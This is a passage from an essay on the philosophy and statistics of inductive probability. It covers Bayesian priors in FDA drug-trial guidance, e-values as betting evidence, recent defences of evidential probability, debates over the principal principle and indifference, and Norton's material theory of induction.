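A company that includes earlier data assumes that the earlier patients are like the new ones, and the agency asks it to justify this. If a drug works in adults and a company wants to sell it for children, the adult results could be strong enough to outweigh any result in children, so the company has to discount them. One method is a mixture prior, which gives some weight to the adult results and some to a vague prior. Suppose the adult trials put the effect at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the vague prior is centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Each starts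 with a weight of 0.5. If a trial in children finds an effect of 0.45, with a standard error of 0.2, the weight on the adult results rises to 0.83. If it finds −0.1, with the same standard error, the weight falls to 0.11.

The initial weight of 0.5 is a judgement about how far children resemble adults, and the frequencies in the trials do not determine it. The FDA recommends consulting medical experts to form this judgement and fixing it before the trial begins. Similarly, the agency says researchers may treat the effects in several groups of patients as exchangeable if they have no reason to expect a larger effect in one group than in another, but not if a cancer drug attacks a molecule that only one group's tumours have. This is de Finetti's view of exchangeability rather than Carnap's early one.

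Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, tells companies that the draft's central message is that the agency allows Bayesian methods but requires companies to justify their priors and success criteria and to examine beforehand how the design would perform.

### E-values

Since about 2020, statisticians have developed the e-value, a measure of evidence that keeps its error guarantee even if researchers look at the data whenever they like. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data, and its average would be at most 1 if the null hypothesis were true. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) explain it as the result of betting against the null hypothesis at fair prices.

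Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair. A bettor starts with £1 and stakes all she has on every toss, in a bet that multiplies her money by 1.6 for heads and by 0.4 for tails. If the coin is fair, her expected gain is zero, since 1/2 × 1.6 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 1. After eight heads and two tails she has 1.6^8 × 0.4² ≈ £6.87, which is her e-value. Another eight heads and two tails would bring it to about £47. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that, if the coin is fair, the chance that she will ever have £20 or more is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long she plays or when she chooses to stop.

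The £6.87 is also the Bayes factor for a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads against a fair one. Any Bayes factor against a null hypothesis that fixes all the probabilities of the data is an e-value. This partly answers Mayo. A Bayesian who gives such a hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2 will lower its probability to 0.05 only if the Bayes factor against it reaches 19. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that this will ever happen is at most 1/19, however often she checks the data. This guarantee holds even if her prior for the alternative was not sensible, because a bad prior is just a bad way to bet, and it only reduces her power to detect a real effect.

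Most null hypotheses in practice leave something unspecified, such as how much patients vary. A Bayes factor is then not usually an e-value, because it averages over the possibilities the null hypothesis allows, and its expected value may exceed 1 under some of them. Chugg and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, the analyst can choose any prior for the alternative, and exactly one prior for the null hypothesis then makes the Bayes factor an e-value, so the analyst's opinions can shape the first prior but not the second.

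Researchers can also multiply e-values from independent studies, even if someone ran the second study only because the first looked promising. Ordinary p-values lose their guarantee in that situation. However, e-values require stronger data. Eight or more heads in ten tosses has a p-value of about 0.055 for a fair coin, but an e-value of 6.87 converts to a p-value of 1/6.87, or about 0.15. To reach an e-value of 20 in Lindley's case with the wide alternative, the average would have to be 3.9 standard errors from 0 instead of 1.96.

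The e-value also depends on how a person bets. On Lindley's 10,000 measurements, someone who starts with £1 and spreads it as widely as his Bayesian did ends with about 7p, while someone who bets it on μ being 0.02 ends with £6.82. Both e-values are valid, so people who agree on the null hypothesis and the data can still report very different evidence. Chugg and colleagues concede that e-values are only partly independent of the analyst. A low e-value may not favour the null hypothesis, since a bettor who risks nothing always ends with £1.

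E-values can count against a hypothesis even when nobody has a serious alternative to it. If a program such as zip can compress a string of supposedly random bits, the string probably isn't random, even though nobody believes that the program describes how the string arose. In a suitable code, each bit saved doubles the e-value, so saving ten bits gives an e-value of 1,024.

A regulator still needs a prior to calculate the probability that a drug works. Suppose a trial gives an e-value of 20, which is also the Bayes factor in favour of the drug working. If one in ten such drugs works, the probability that this one does is about 0.69. If half of them work, it is about 0.95.

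## 2000–2026: New defences of evidential probability and their critics

After a drug trial, a regulator's degree of belief that the drug works still depends partly on her prior, and de Finetti would let her start from any consistent prior. But a patient who asks how probable it is that the drug works wants to know what the evidence supports, and he cares about the regulator's opinion only as a guide to that. Since about 2000, several philosophers have again defended a probability fixed by the evidence, now usually called evidential probability. But Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, found that most philosophers still sided with the first critics of Carnap's inductive logic, even though scholars were reconsidering almost every other part of his philosophy.

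The new defenders kept Carnap's idea that the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis does not depend on what anyone believes. They disagree with him, and with each other, about whether anyone can calculate that degree.

### Maher: a concept of ordinary language

In papers from 2006 and 2010, Maher starts from everyday English, where he finds two senses of "probability". Physical probability belongs to a type of experiment, such as tossing a certain coin. Inductive probability relates one proposition to another, as Carnap's probability1 does.

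Like many ordinary concepts, inductive probability is vague. Maher thinks the probability that humans evolved in Africa, given what he knows, has no numerical value. To explicate inductive probability for a limited purpose, one chooses the propositions of interest, treats everything else one knows as fixed background, and defines a function that agrees well enough with the vague judgements people already make. Carnap's last system is one such function. Nobody has to show that it is the only correct function or that it covers all of science.

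Maher uses this aim to answer several standard objections. One is that Carnap needed a single correct language for science, which nobody has. Carnap had always denied that there was one, and his last system assigns values to propositions, which people can express in many languages. Another objection is that a person's total evidence is hard to specify. Someone who watches a coin land also learns when it landed, how it bounced, what noise it made, and that she has learned all this. Maher replies that a short proposition will usually capture the evidence relevant to the question.

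A third objection is that science keeps changing its vocabulary, and degrees of confirmation would have to change with it. In Carnap's last system, adding new families of properties does not change the old values. A problem would arise only if science showed that some type of property, such as colour or weight, was not a single type after all, and Maher could not think of a case. Chemists once measured bodies by their content of phlogiston, a supposed substance that escaped in burning. They now think that no body contains any, so the quantity is useless, but it is still a type of property.

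These replies show that Carnap did not make several of the mistakes attributed to him, but they also make his programme less ambitious. If a good function is one that agrees with our existing judgements of support, it cannot help two people whose judgements conflict. Maher grants that Carnap's systems give universal laws a probability of zero and cover only very simple subject matter, without relations, continuous quantities or rich background knowledge. He thinks others can repair both faults, and he counts the models of Bayesian statisticians as further explications of inductive probability. On that view, the prior in the Pfizer–BioNTech trial only had to come close enough to what the evidence of 2020 supported, and did not have to measure anyone's belief.

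### Support without a believer

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson assumed a measure of how plausible hypotheses are intrinsically, prior to any investigation, but he did not define it or seek a formula for it. On his account, a person's evidence is everything she knows, and the evidential probability of a hypothesis for her is its plausibility conditional on all of that knowledge. He pointed out that Bayesians who call some priors reasonable and others not rely on equally vague judgements of plausibility.

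By equating evidence with knowledge, Timothy Williamson solves a problem that Carnap left open. Suppose you see someone put one red ball and one black ball into an empty bag. You then watch ten thousand draws, with the ball put back each time. Given what you know, the probability that every draw will be red is 1 in 2^10,000. If every draw is red, you should doubt that there is a black ball in the bag. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot produce this doubt, because a statement with probability 1 keeps that probability after every update. On Williamson's account, after so many red draws you no longer know that the black ball went in. That statement is then no longer part of your evidence, so its probability can fall.

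A drawback of this view is that people may be unable to tell what their evidence is. A doctor may be sure of a laboratory result on a sample that a technician has mislabelled. If the result is false, it is not something she knows, so it is not part of her evidence, and she will calculate the wrong probability without noticing the mistake. Someone who wants a rule she can apply from her own point of view will find this unhelpful. Carnap's requirement of total evidence has a similar problem, though, because a person can be wrong about which observations she has made.

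Timothy Williamson also distinguished evidential probability from the beliefs of an ideally rational person. His example is a logical truth so complicated that, on our evidence, very probably nobody is confident of it. An ideal reasoner with the same evidence would be confident of it and aware of being so, and could therefore hardly believe that nobody is confident of it. So the evidence can strongly support a claim that an ideal reasoner with that evidence would reject.

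Nevin Climenhaga argued for a similar separation in his 2024 paper "Epistemic Probabilities Are Degrees of Support, Not Degrees of (Rational) Belief". His main argument concerns evidence that a person already has. The urn example for Bayes' theorem can illustrate it. Yesterday you drew a blue ball from an urn of three. Today you learn that a fair coin toss had decided whether the urn held two blue balls and one red, or one blue and two red. The probability that it held two blue balls is 2/3, as before, calculated from likelihoods of 2/3 and 1/3. But you saw the blue ball, so your degree of belief that you drew one is 1 under both hypotheses. If you use those degrees of belief as the likelihoods in Bayes' theorem, you get 1/2 instead of 2/3.

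Climenhaga concludes that the probabilities in such calculations measure degrees of support, such as the degree to which "two blue and one red" supports "blue", which does not depend on your history. One could instead read 2/3 and 1/3 as the degrees of belief that you would have had if you had not seen the ball, but what you would have believed depends on accidents. For example, if nobody had let you draw, you might never have heard of the urn.

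The example is a good argument against identifying these probabilities with anyone's actual beliefs. It is a weaker one against Carnap's credibility function, which also gives 2/3 and 1/3 because it describes what someone would believe given only that evidence. The example also relies on a coin to supply the prior. If nobody knows how the urn was filled, the claim that probabilities are degrees of support does not determine what those degrees are.

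### Jon Williamson: fit the chances, then spread belief evenly

Jon Williamson, another British philosopher, offered a rule that does give numbers. His *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010) combines the two kinds of probability more explicitly than any other recent work in philosophy. Under his rule, a person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability and fit the chances, as far as she can know them from her evidence. Within these limits, she must spread her belief as evenly as possible over the basic possibilities she can express in her language. Gallow (2020), in *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible*, notes that Jon Williamson requires only that she spread her belief evenly enough, because in some infinite cases no distribution is the most even one.

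The usual measure of evenness is entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes brought into this subject from information theory in 1957. For possibilities with probabilities p1, p2, …, pn it is

H = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + … + pn ln pn).

Under the maximum entropy rule, a person should choose, from the distributions her evidence allows, the one with the highest entropy, H. Suppose she knows only that the chance of rain tomorrow lies between 0.7 and 0.9. A belief of 0.7 in rain has an entropy of 0.61, a belief of 0.8 has 0.50, and a belief of 0.9 has 0.33, so she should believe in rain to degree 0.7. Or suppose a ball is blue, red or yellow, and the chance of blue is 0.5. Her belief in blue must be 0.5, and she should divide the other half equally between red and yellow, giving each 0.25. That distribution has an entropy of 1.04, while 0.4 for red and 0.1 for yellow would give 0.94.

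The first answer looks odd because 0.7 is the lowest value the chance of rain could have. On Lewis's principle, someone who spread her belief evenly over the possible chances would believe in rain to degree 0.8. Jon Williamson defends choosing 0.7, the possible value closest to even odds, as a form of caution. Suppose her loss is −ln b, where b is her degree of belief in whatever happens. If the chance of rain is 0.7, her expected loss is 0.61 with a belief of 0.7 and 0.64 with a belief of 0.8. If the chance is 0.9, the expected losses are 0.44 and 0.36 respectively. A belief of 0.7 therefore minimises her worst-case expected loss, but does worse than 0.8 when the chance is high. Whether to guard against the worst case depends on her attitude to risk rather than on the weather reports.

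The rule also depends on how she describes the outcomes. If she counts light and dark yellow as separate possibilities, the half of her belief not assigned to blue is split among three cases instead of two. Her belief in red falls from 1/4 to 1/6, although she has learned nothing about the ball. Landes, Wallmann and Williamson (2021), in *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable*, accept this dependence. They say a person has one language at a time, so she never holds two degrees of belief in the same proposition, and they see no problem if people with different languages disagree. This is a small problem, though, since two doctors with the same evidence could give a patient different answers only because their vocabularies differ.

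Maximum entropy gives each of the sixteen state-descriptions for four balls a probability of 1/16. Carnap had rejected these weights because nobody who uses them can learn from earlier balls. In Jon Williamson's account, people learn by gathering evidence about chances. An observed frequency is such evidence, and a frequentist confidence interval can express how far it narrows the chance down. After 90 black balls in 100 draws, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, so belief that the next ball is black should be 0.83. With a 99 per cent interval it should be 0.80. The choice of confidence level therefore affects how far an observed frequency moves belief, as the choice of λ did for Carnap, and logic does not settle either value.

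A dispute about dice bears on whether maximum entropy is a good account of ignorance. *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (Yu 2025) gives the example of a person who knows only that a die has six faces, and then learns that its expected roll is 5 instead of the usual 3.5. Maximum entropy assigns probabilities of about 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.14, 0.25 and 0.48 to faces one through six. Brian Skyrms showed in 1985 how a Bayesian can reach the same numbers. The Bayesian considers every possible sequence of a great many rolls, weights them equally, and discards those whose average is not close to 5. The frequencies of the faces in the remaining sequences approach the maximum entropy values.

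Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found in 1971 that equal weights on sequences make a person practically certain, before learning anything, that the average will be near 3.5, because almost all long sequences have such an average. Yu replies that a probability of 1 in an infinite space does not rule out the alternatives, and that any difficulty here would affect every way of enlarging the space. The reply is fair up to a point, but someone with these weights treats the rolls as independent throws of a fair die. If a long run averages 5, she will attribute it to luck and still expect the next rolls to average 3.5, which is not how a person who knew nothing about the die would react.

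### Does following the chances require indifference?

Most philosophers accept some version of Lewis's Principal Principle, and most distrust the principle of indifference. Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015), in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, a paper that appeared in print in 2017, argue that this combination is unstable. Their example has two medical tests. You know that test A has a 0.8 chance of a positive result, and you know nothing about test F. By the Principal Principle, you should believe to degree 0.8 that A is positive. Two further judgements seem reasonable:

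- If you learn that F is positive, your belief about A should stay at 0.8, since nothing connects the tests.
- If you learn only that the two results are the same, both positive or both negative, your belief about A should again stay at 0.8, since you know nothing about F.

Let q be your initial degree of belief that F is positive. By the first judgement the tests are independent for you, so the probability that both are positive is 0.8q, and the probability that both are negative is 0.2(1 − q). Once you learn that the results match, your belief that A is positive becomes

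0.8q / [0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)].

This equals 0.8 only if q is 1/2. If q were 0.2, learning of a match would lower your belief about A to 0.5, and if q were 0.6, it would raise it to about 0.86. Anyone who accepts both judgements must therefore believe in a positive F to degree 1/2, in line with the principle of indifference. The argument works for any chance strictly between 0 and 1 in place of 0.8. Hawthorne and colleagues conclude that a subjectivist who bases her beliefs on known chances must either accept indifference as well or give up both.

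Gyenis and Wroński (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, point out that the derivation does not need chances. If 0.8 is merely your opinion about A, from whatever source, and neither a positive F nor a match would change it, q must still be 1/2. The conclusion follows from the two independence assumptions. The second already resembles indifference, because accepting it means treating ignorance about F as a reason to expect no effect.

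This seems right. If you suspected that F was seldom positive, news of a match would be a reason to think that both tests were negative. You can ignore that possibility only if you consider F exactly as likely to be positive as not. Landes and colleagues reply that both judgements belong to the ordinary standards of what is reasonable, which are also the grounds for Lewis's principle. They give the example of a goat farmer who knows that a kid called Ashley has a 0.7 chance of being brown, then learns that Ashley and another kid, Francis, are identical twins. Her belief about Ashley should plainly stay at 0.7. But she has learned that the twins have the same genes, so she should raise or lower her belief about Francis to match. Learning that two unrelated tests happened to agree gives a different kind of information.

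Michael Titelbaum and Casey Hart described a case in which the second judgement clearly fails. You are about to toss a fair coin, and Speedy is one of six horses in a race about which you know nothing else. You then learn that the coin lands heads if and only if Speedy wins. If you had given Speedy a probability of 1/6, your belief in heads must fall from 1/2 to 1/6. Landes and colleagues answer that their condition applies only to simple propositions about which you have no information, and here you know there are six horses. This restriction avoids the counterexample, but whether a proposition counts as simple again depends on the language.

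Lewis had not defined admissible evidence. In *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017), Richard Pettigrew proposes that evidence is admissible for a proposition only if the two are independent according to every chance function that might be the true one. News that two tests agree does not meet this standard. He also shows that a person can follow the chances without being indifferent. Suppose that, for all she knows at the start, the chance that a uranium sample will decay in the next hour could be anything from 0 to 1. If she thinks low chances more likely and believes to degree 0.2 that the sample will decay, she still follows whatever chance she later learns.

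His account also has an awkward result, which Landes and colleagues illustrate with a windsurfer. She knows that a coin in Quito has a 0.5 chance of landing heads tomorrow, and she knows when high tide will be at her beach. If she started with enough confidence in possible chance functions that connect tides with coins, she may believe in heads to degree 0.99 and still satisfy Pettigrew's version of the principle. That belief is unreasonable because the tide is irrelevant to the coin, but this judgement of irrelevance does not come from the Principal Principle. Accepting this objection does not require accepting what Landes and colleagues say about the matching tests.

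Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, also reject the 2017 argument, and they see a problem with requiring admissible evidence to be independent of the outcome. With a fair six-sided die, "four or five" is independent of "odd", because each has the same probability whether or not the other is true. But if the die is rolled again whenever a six comes up, there are five equally likely results, and because five is prime, no two nontrivial events are independent. Hardly any evidence could be admissible in a small model of this kind. They recommend a different account of admissibility, or a principle that does not mention it.

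Gallow argues that the Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle contradict each other. In a language with two basic statements, "A" and "the chance of A is 1/3", indifference gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. The probability of A, given that its chance is 1/3, is then 1/2, but the Principal Principle requires 1/3. Adding more statements of either kind does not remove the conflict.

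The contradiction affects indifference over complete descriptions. Hawthorne and colleagues concluded only that each simple statement has a probability of 1/2, which can be consistent with following the chances. For example, suppose the chance statement has a probability of 1/2, and A has a probability of 1/3 if that statement is true and 2/3 if it is false. A then also has a probability of 1/2.

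Jon Williamson avoids the contradiction in another way. He treats information about a chance as a new constraint, so a person who learns that the chance of A is 1/3 should reset her belief in A to 1/3, whatever her earlier conditional belief was. Wallmann and Williamson, in *The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism*, consider it an advantage that this version does not identify conditional belief with conditional probability. Gallow replies that this replaces Lewis's principle with a different one. In any case, a person who follows Williamson's version cannot always work out from her present probabilities what she ought to believe tomorrow.

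### What symmetry can and cannot settle

Carnap distinguished pure inductive logic, which studies probability functions without giving the predicates any meaning, from its applications. In Manchester, Jeff Paris, Alena Vencovská and their colleagues have developed the pure part into a branch of mathematics, which Paris and Vencovská set out in *Pure Inductive Logic* (2015). They state principles that a rational initial probability function might satisfy, many of them symmetry requirements, and prove which functions satisfy which combinations of principles.

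Some attractive conditions on probability functions cannot be combined. Carnap's old condition, symmetry between individuals, leaves many functions. One can add symmetry between predicates, and between a predicate and its negation. The most general condition requires probabilities to stay the same under every rearrangement of the complete possibilities that turns each expressible statement into another expressible statement. For languages with one-place predicates, only one function satisfies it, which corresponds to λ = 0. Someone who uses this function is certain from the start that all individuals are alike, so after seeing one black ball she is sure that every other ball is black. She also gives "one black, one white" a probability of zero, which breaks the rule that every possible sample should have a positive probability.

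Requirements for learning from experience also conflict. Carnap thought that seeing one black ball should make it more probable that another is black. A natural extension is that learning that one ball is black should never make it less probable that another is black and large, whatever else one knows. Christopher Nix and Paris proved in 2006 that this principle, together with the usual symmetries and positive probability for every possible sample, leads to a new family of functions that shares only extreme cases with Carnap's.

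With four basic kinds of ball, a person who uses one of the new functions might be certain that one kind has a chance of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, without knowing which kind is favoured. Suppose she sees a million balls, of which 40 per cent are large and black and 20 per cent are of each other kind. She becomes sure that large black balls are favoured, and still gives a probability of 0.7 to the next ball being large and black. Hardly anyone would want to predict this way, although the principle that leads to it looked harmless.

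Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, derived a single probability function from four requirements, each meant to preserve some feature of deductive logic. One is that information which shares no symbols with a hypothesis or with the existing evidence should not affect the hypothesis's probability. The resulting function gives each possible case the same weight. Van Horn notes the irony that Carnap had rejected exactly this function. The requirement about irrelevant information explains why. "The first ball is black" and "the second ball is black" share no symbols in Van Horn's language, so neither can be evidence for the other unless a further premise connects them. Van Horn wants people to state such premises openly. That is good practice, but it means that how far the first ball supports a prediction about the second depends entirely on which premises are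 chosen.

Claims that symmetries conflict also need proof. Terrence Fine claimed that no function could jointly satisfy five constraints he had listed on confirmation, and critics of Carnap repeated the claim, but Maher proved that infinitely many functions satisfy all five. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, has since built a logic in which the principle of indifference can be stated exactly, which is impossible in ordinary probability theory. An exact statement prevents contradictions that arise from careless use, but it doesn't determine which language the principle should be applied to.

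### One reasonable prior or several?

If several initial functions satisfy the symmetry requirements, perhaps more than one is reasonable. Philosophers call this view permissivism. The opposite view, called uniqueness, is that a body of evidence supports only one degree of belief in any hypothesis. The two users of Carnap's continuum saw the same ten trials but gave another success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65. A permissivist can accept both opinions as reasonable and still call a probability of 0.01 unreasonable.

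Roger White argued against permissivism in 2005. If the evidence permits either of two opinions, he said, there seems to be no point in weighing it, because a person could become just as rational by taking a pill that produces one of them at random. Miriam Schoenfield answered in 2012 that people weigh evidence by their own standards and think those standards more likely than others to lead to the truth. Under a quadratic score, the person in the example who believes to degree 0.75 expects an inaccuracy of 0.1875 from her own opinion and 0.1975 from the other, so by her own standards she would do worse to take a pill that might give her that opinion.

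The other person can say the same about his. Each has a reason not to switch, but not one that should persuade the other. Permissivists regard this as ordinary reasonable disagreement. A defender of uniqueness will object that a patient who consults both still does not know whether to rely on 0.75 or 0.65. But uniqueness does not help the patient either unless somebody can say which number is correct, and the arguments for uniqueness give no way to tell. More trials would bring the two opinions together, so the disagreement matters mainly where evidence is scarce.

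Work published in 2025 shows that the question is still open. Eagle (2025), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, defends probability as a framework for evidential support and draws a distinction close to Carnap's between firmness and increase in firmness. One of the main objections Eagle discusses is that such an account makes support arbitrary. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, treats probability as an extension of logic and holds that induction needs only coherence between beliefs and information. But coherence does not exclude any of the priors in dispute. Costa concedes this about Jeffreys, who gives the law that the sun always rises a prior probability of 1/2, a figure that no data could supply.

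### Norton: no universal rules of induction

John Norton, a philosopher of physics in Pittsburgh, thinks that everyone in this debate is looking for a rule of logic that justifies all inductive inferences, and that no such rule exists. In "A Material Theory of Induction" (2003) he compared two arguments of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. The first argument is strong and the second very weak, because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their melting point, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. On Norton's view, facts like these justify each inductive inference within its own field.

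Carnap's formula illustrates the problem. With λ = 2 and an initial probability of 1/2, if ten samples have melted at the stated temperature, it gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will too, whether the samples are bismuth or wax. A chemist would want a much smaller λ for bismuth, but only because she already knows what an element is.

A defender of evidential probability can include the chemistry in the evidence. Given that elements have fixed melting points, ten samples of bismuth support the generalisation much more strongly than ten samples of wax do. This answers the example, and Timothy Williamson's account already allows for it, since the evidence in that account is everything a person knows. But Norton's objection applies again to the question of how strongly the earlier experiments supported the claim about elements. The defender holds that there is a degree of support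 at every stage, down to the initial plausibility of hypotheses before any evidence, whereas Norton denies that there is any support in the absence of facts.

In a 2019 paper he argued more formally that no calculus of induction can be both complete and non-trivial. If the only input is the deductive relations among propositions, the symmetries of those relations force the calculus to give uninformative answers. Anyone who wants more informative answers has to add judgements of support from outside. Both the Manchester theorems and Van Horn's equal weights fit this argument well.

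Norton's own view faces a regress, because scientists learned by induction that elements have fixed melting points, and that induction relied on earlier facts also learned by induction. He accepts that inductive inferences support one another without any first one, like the stones of an arch. Builders need scaffolding to put up an arch, and he similarly allows scientists to begin with provisional hypotheses and justify them later. A Bayesian would call such a hypothesis a prior and ask how much confidence it deserved when the scientists adopted it.
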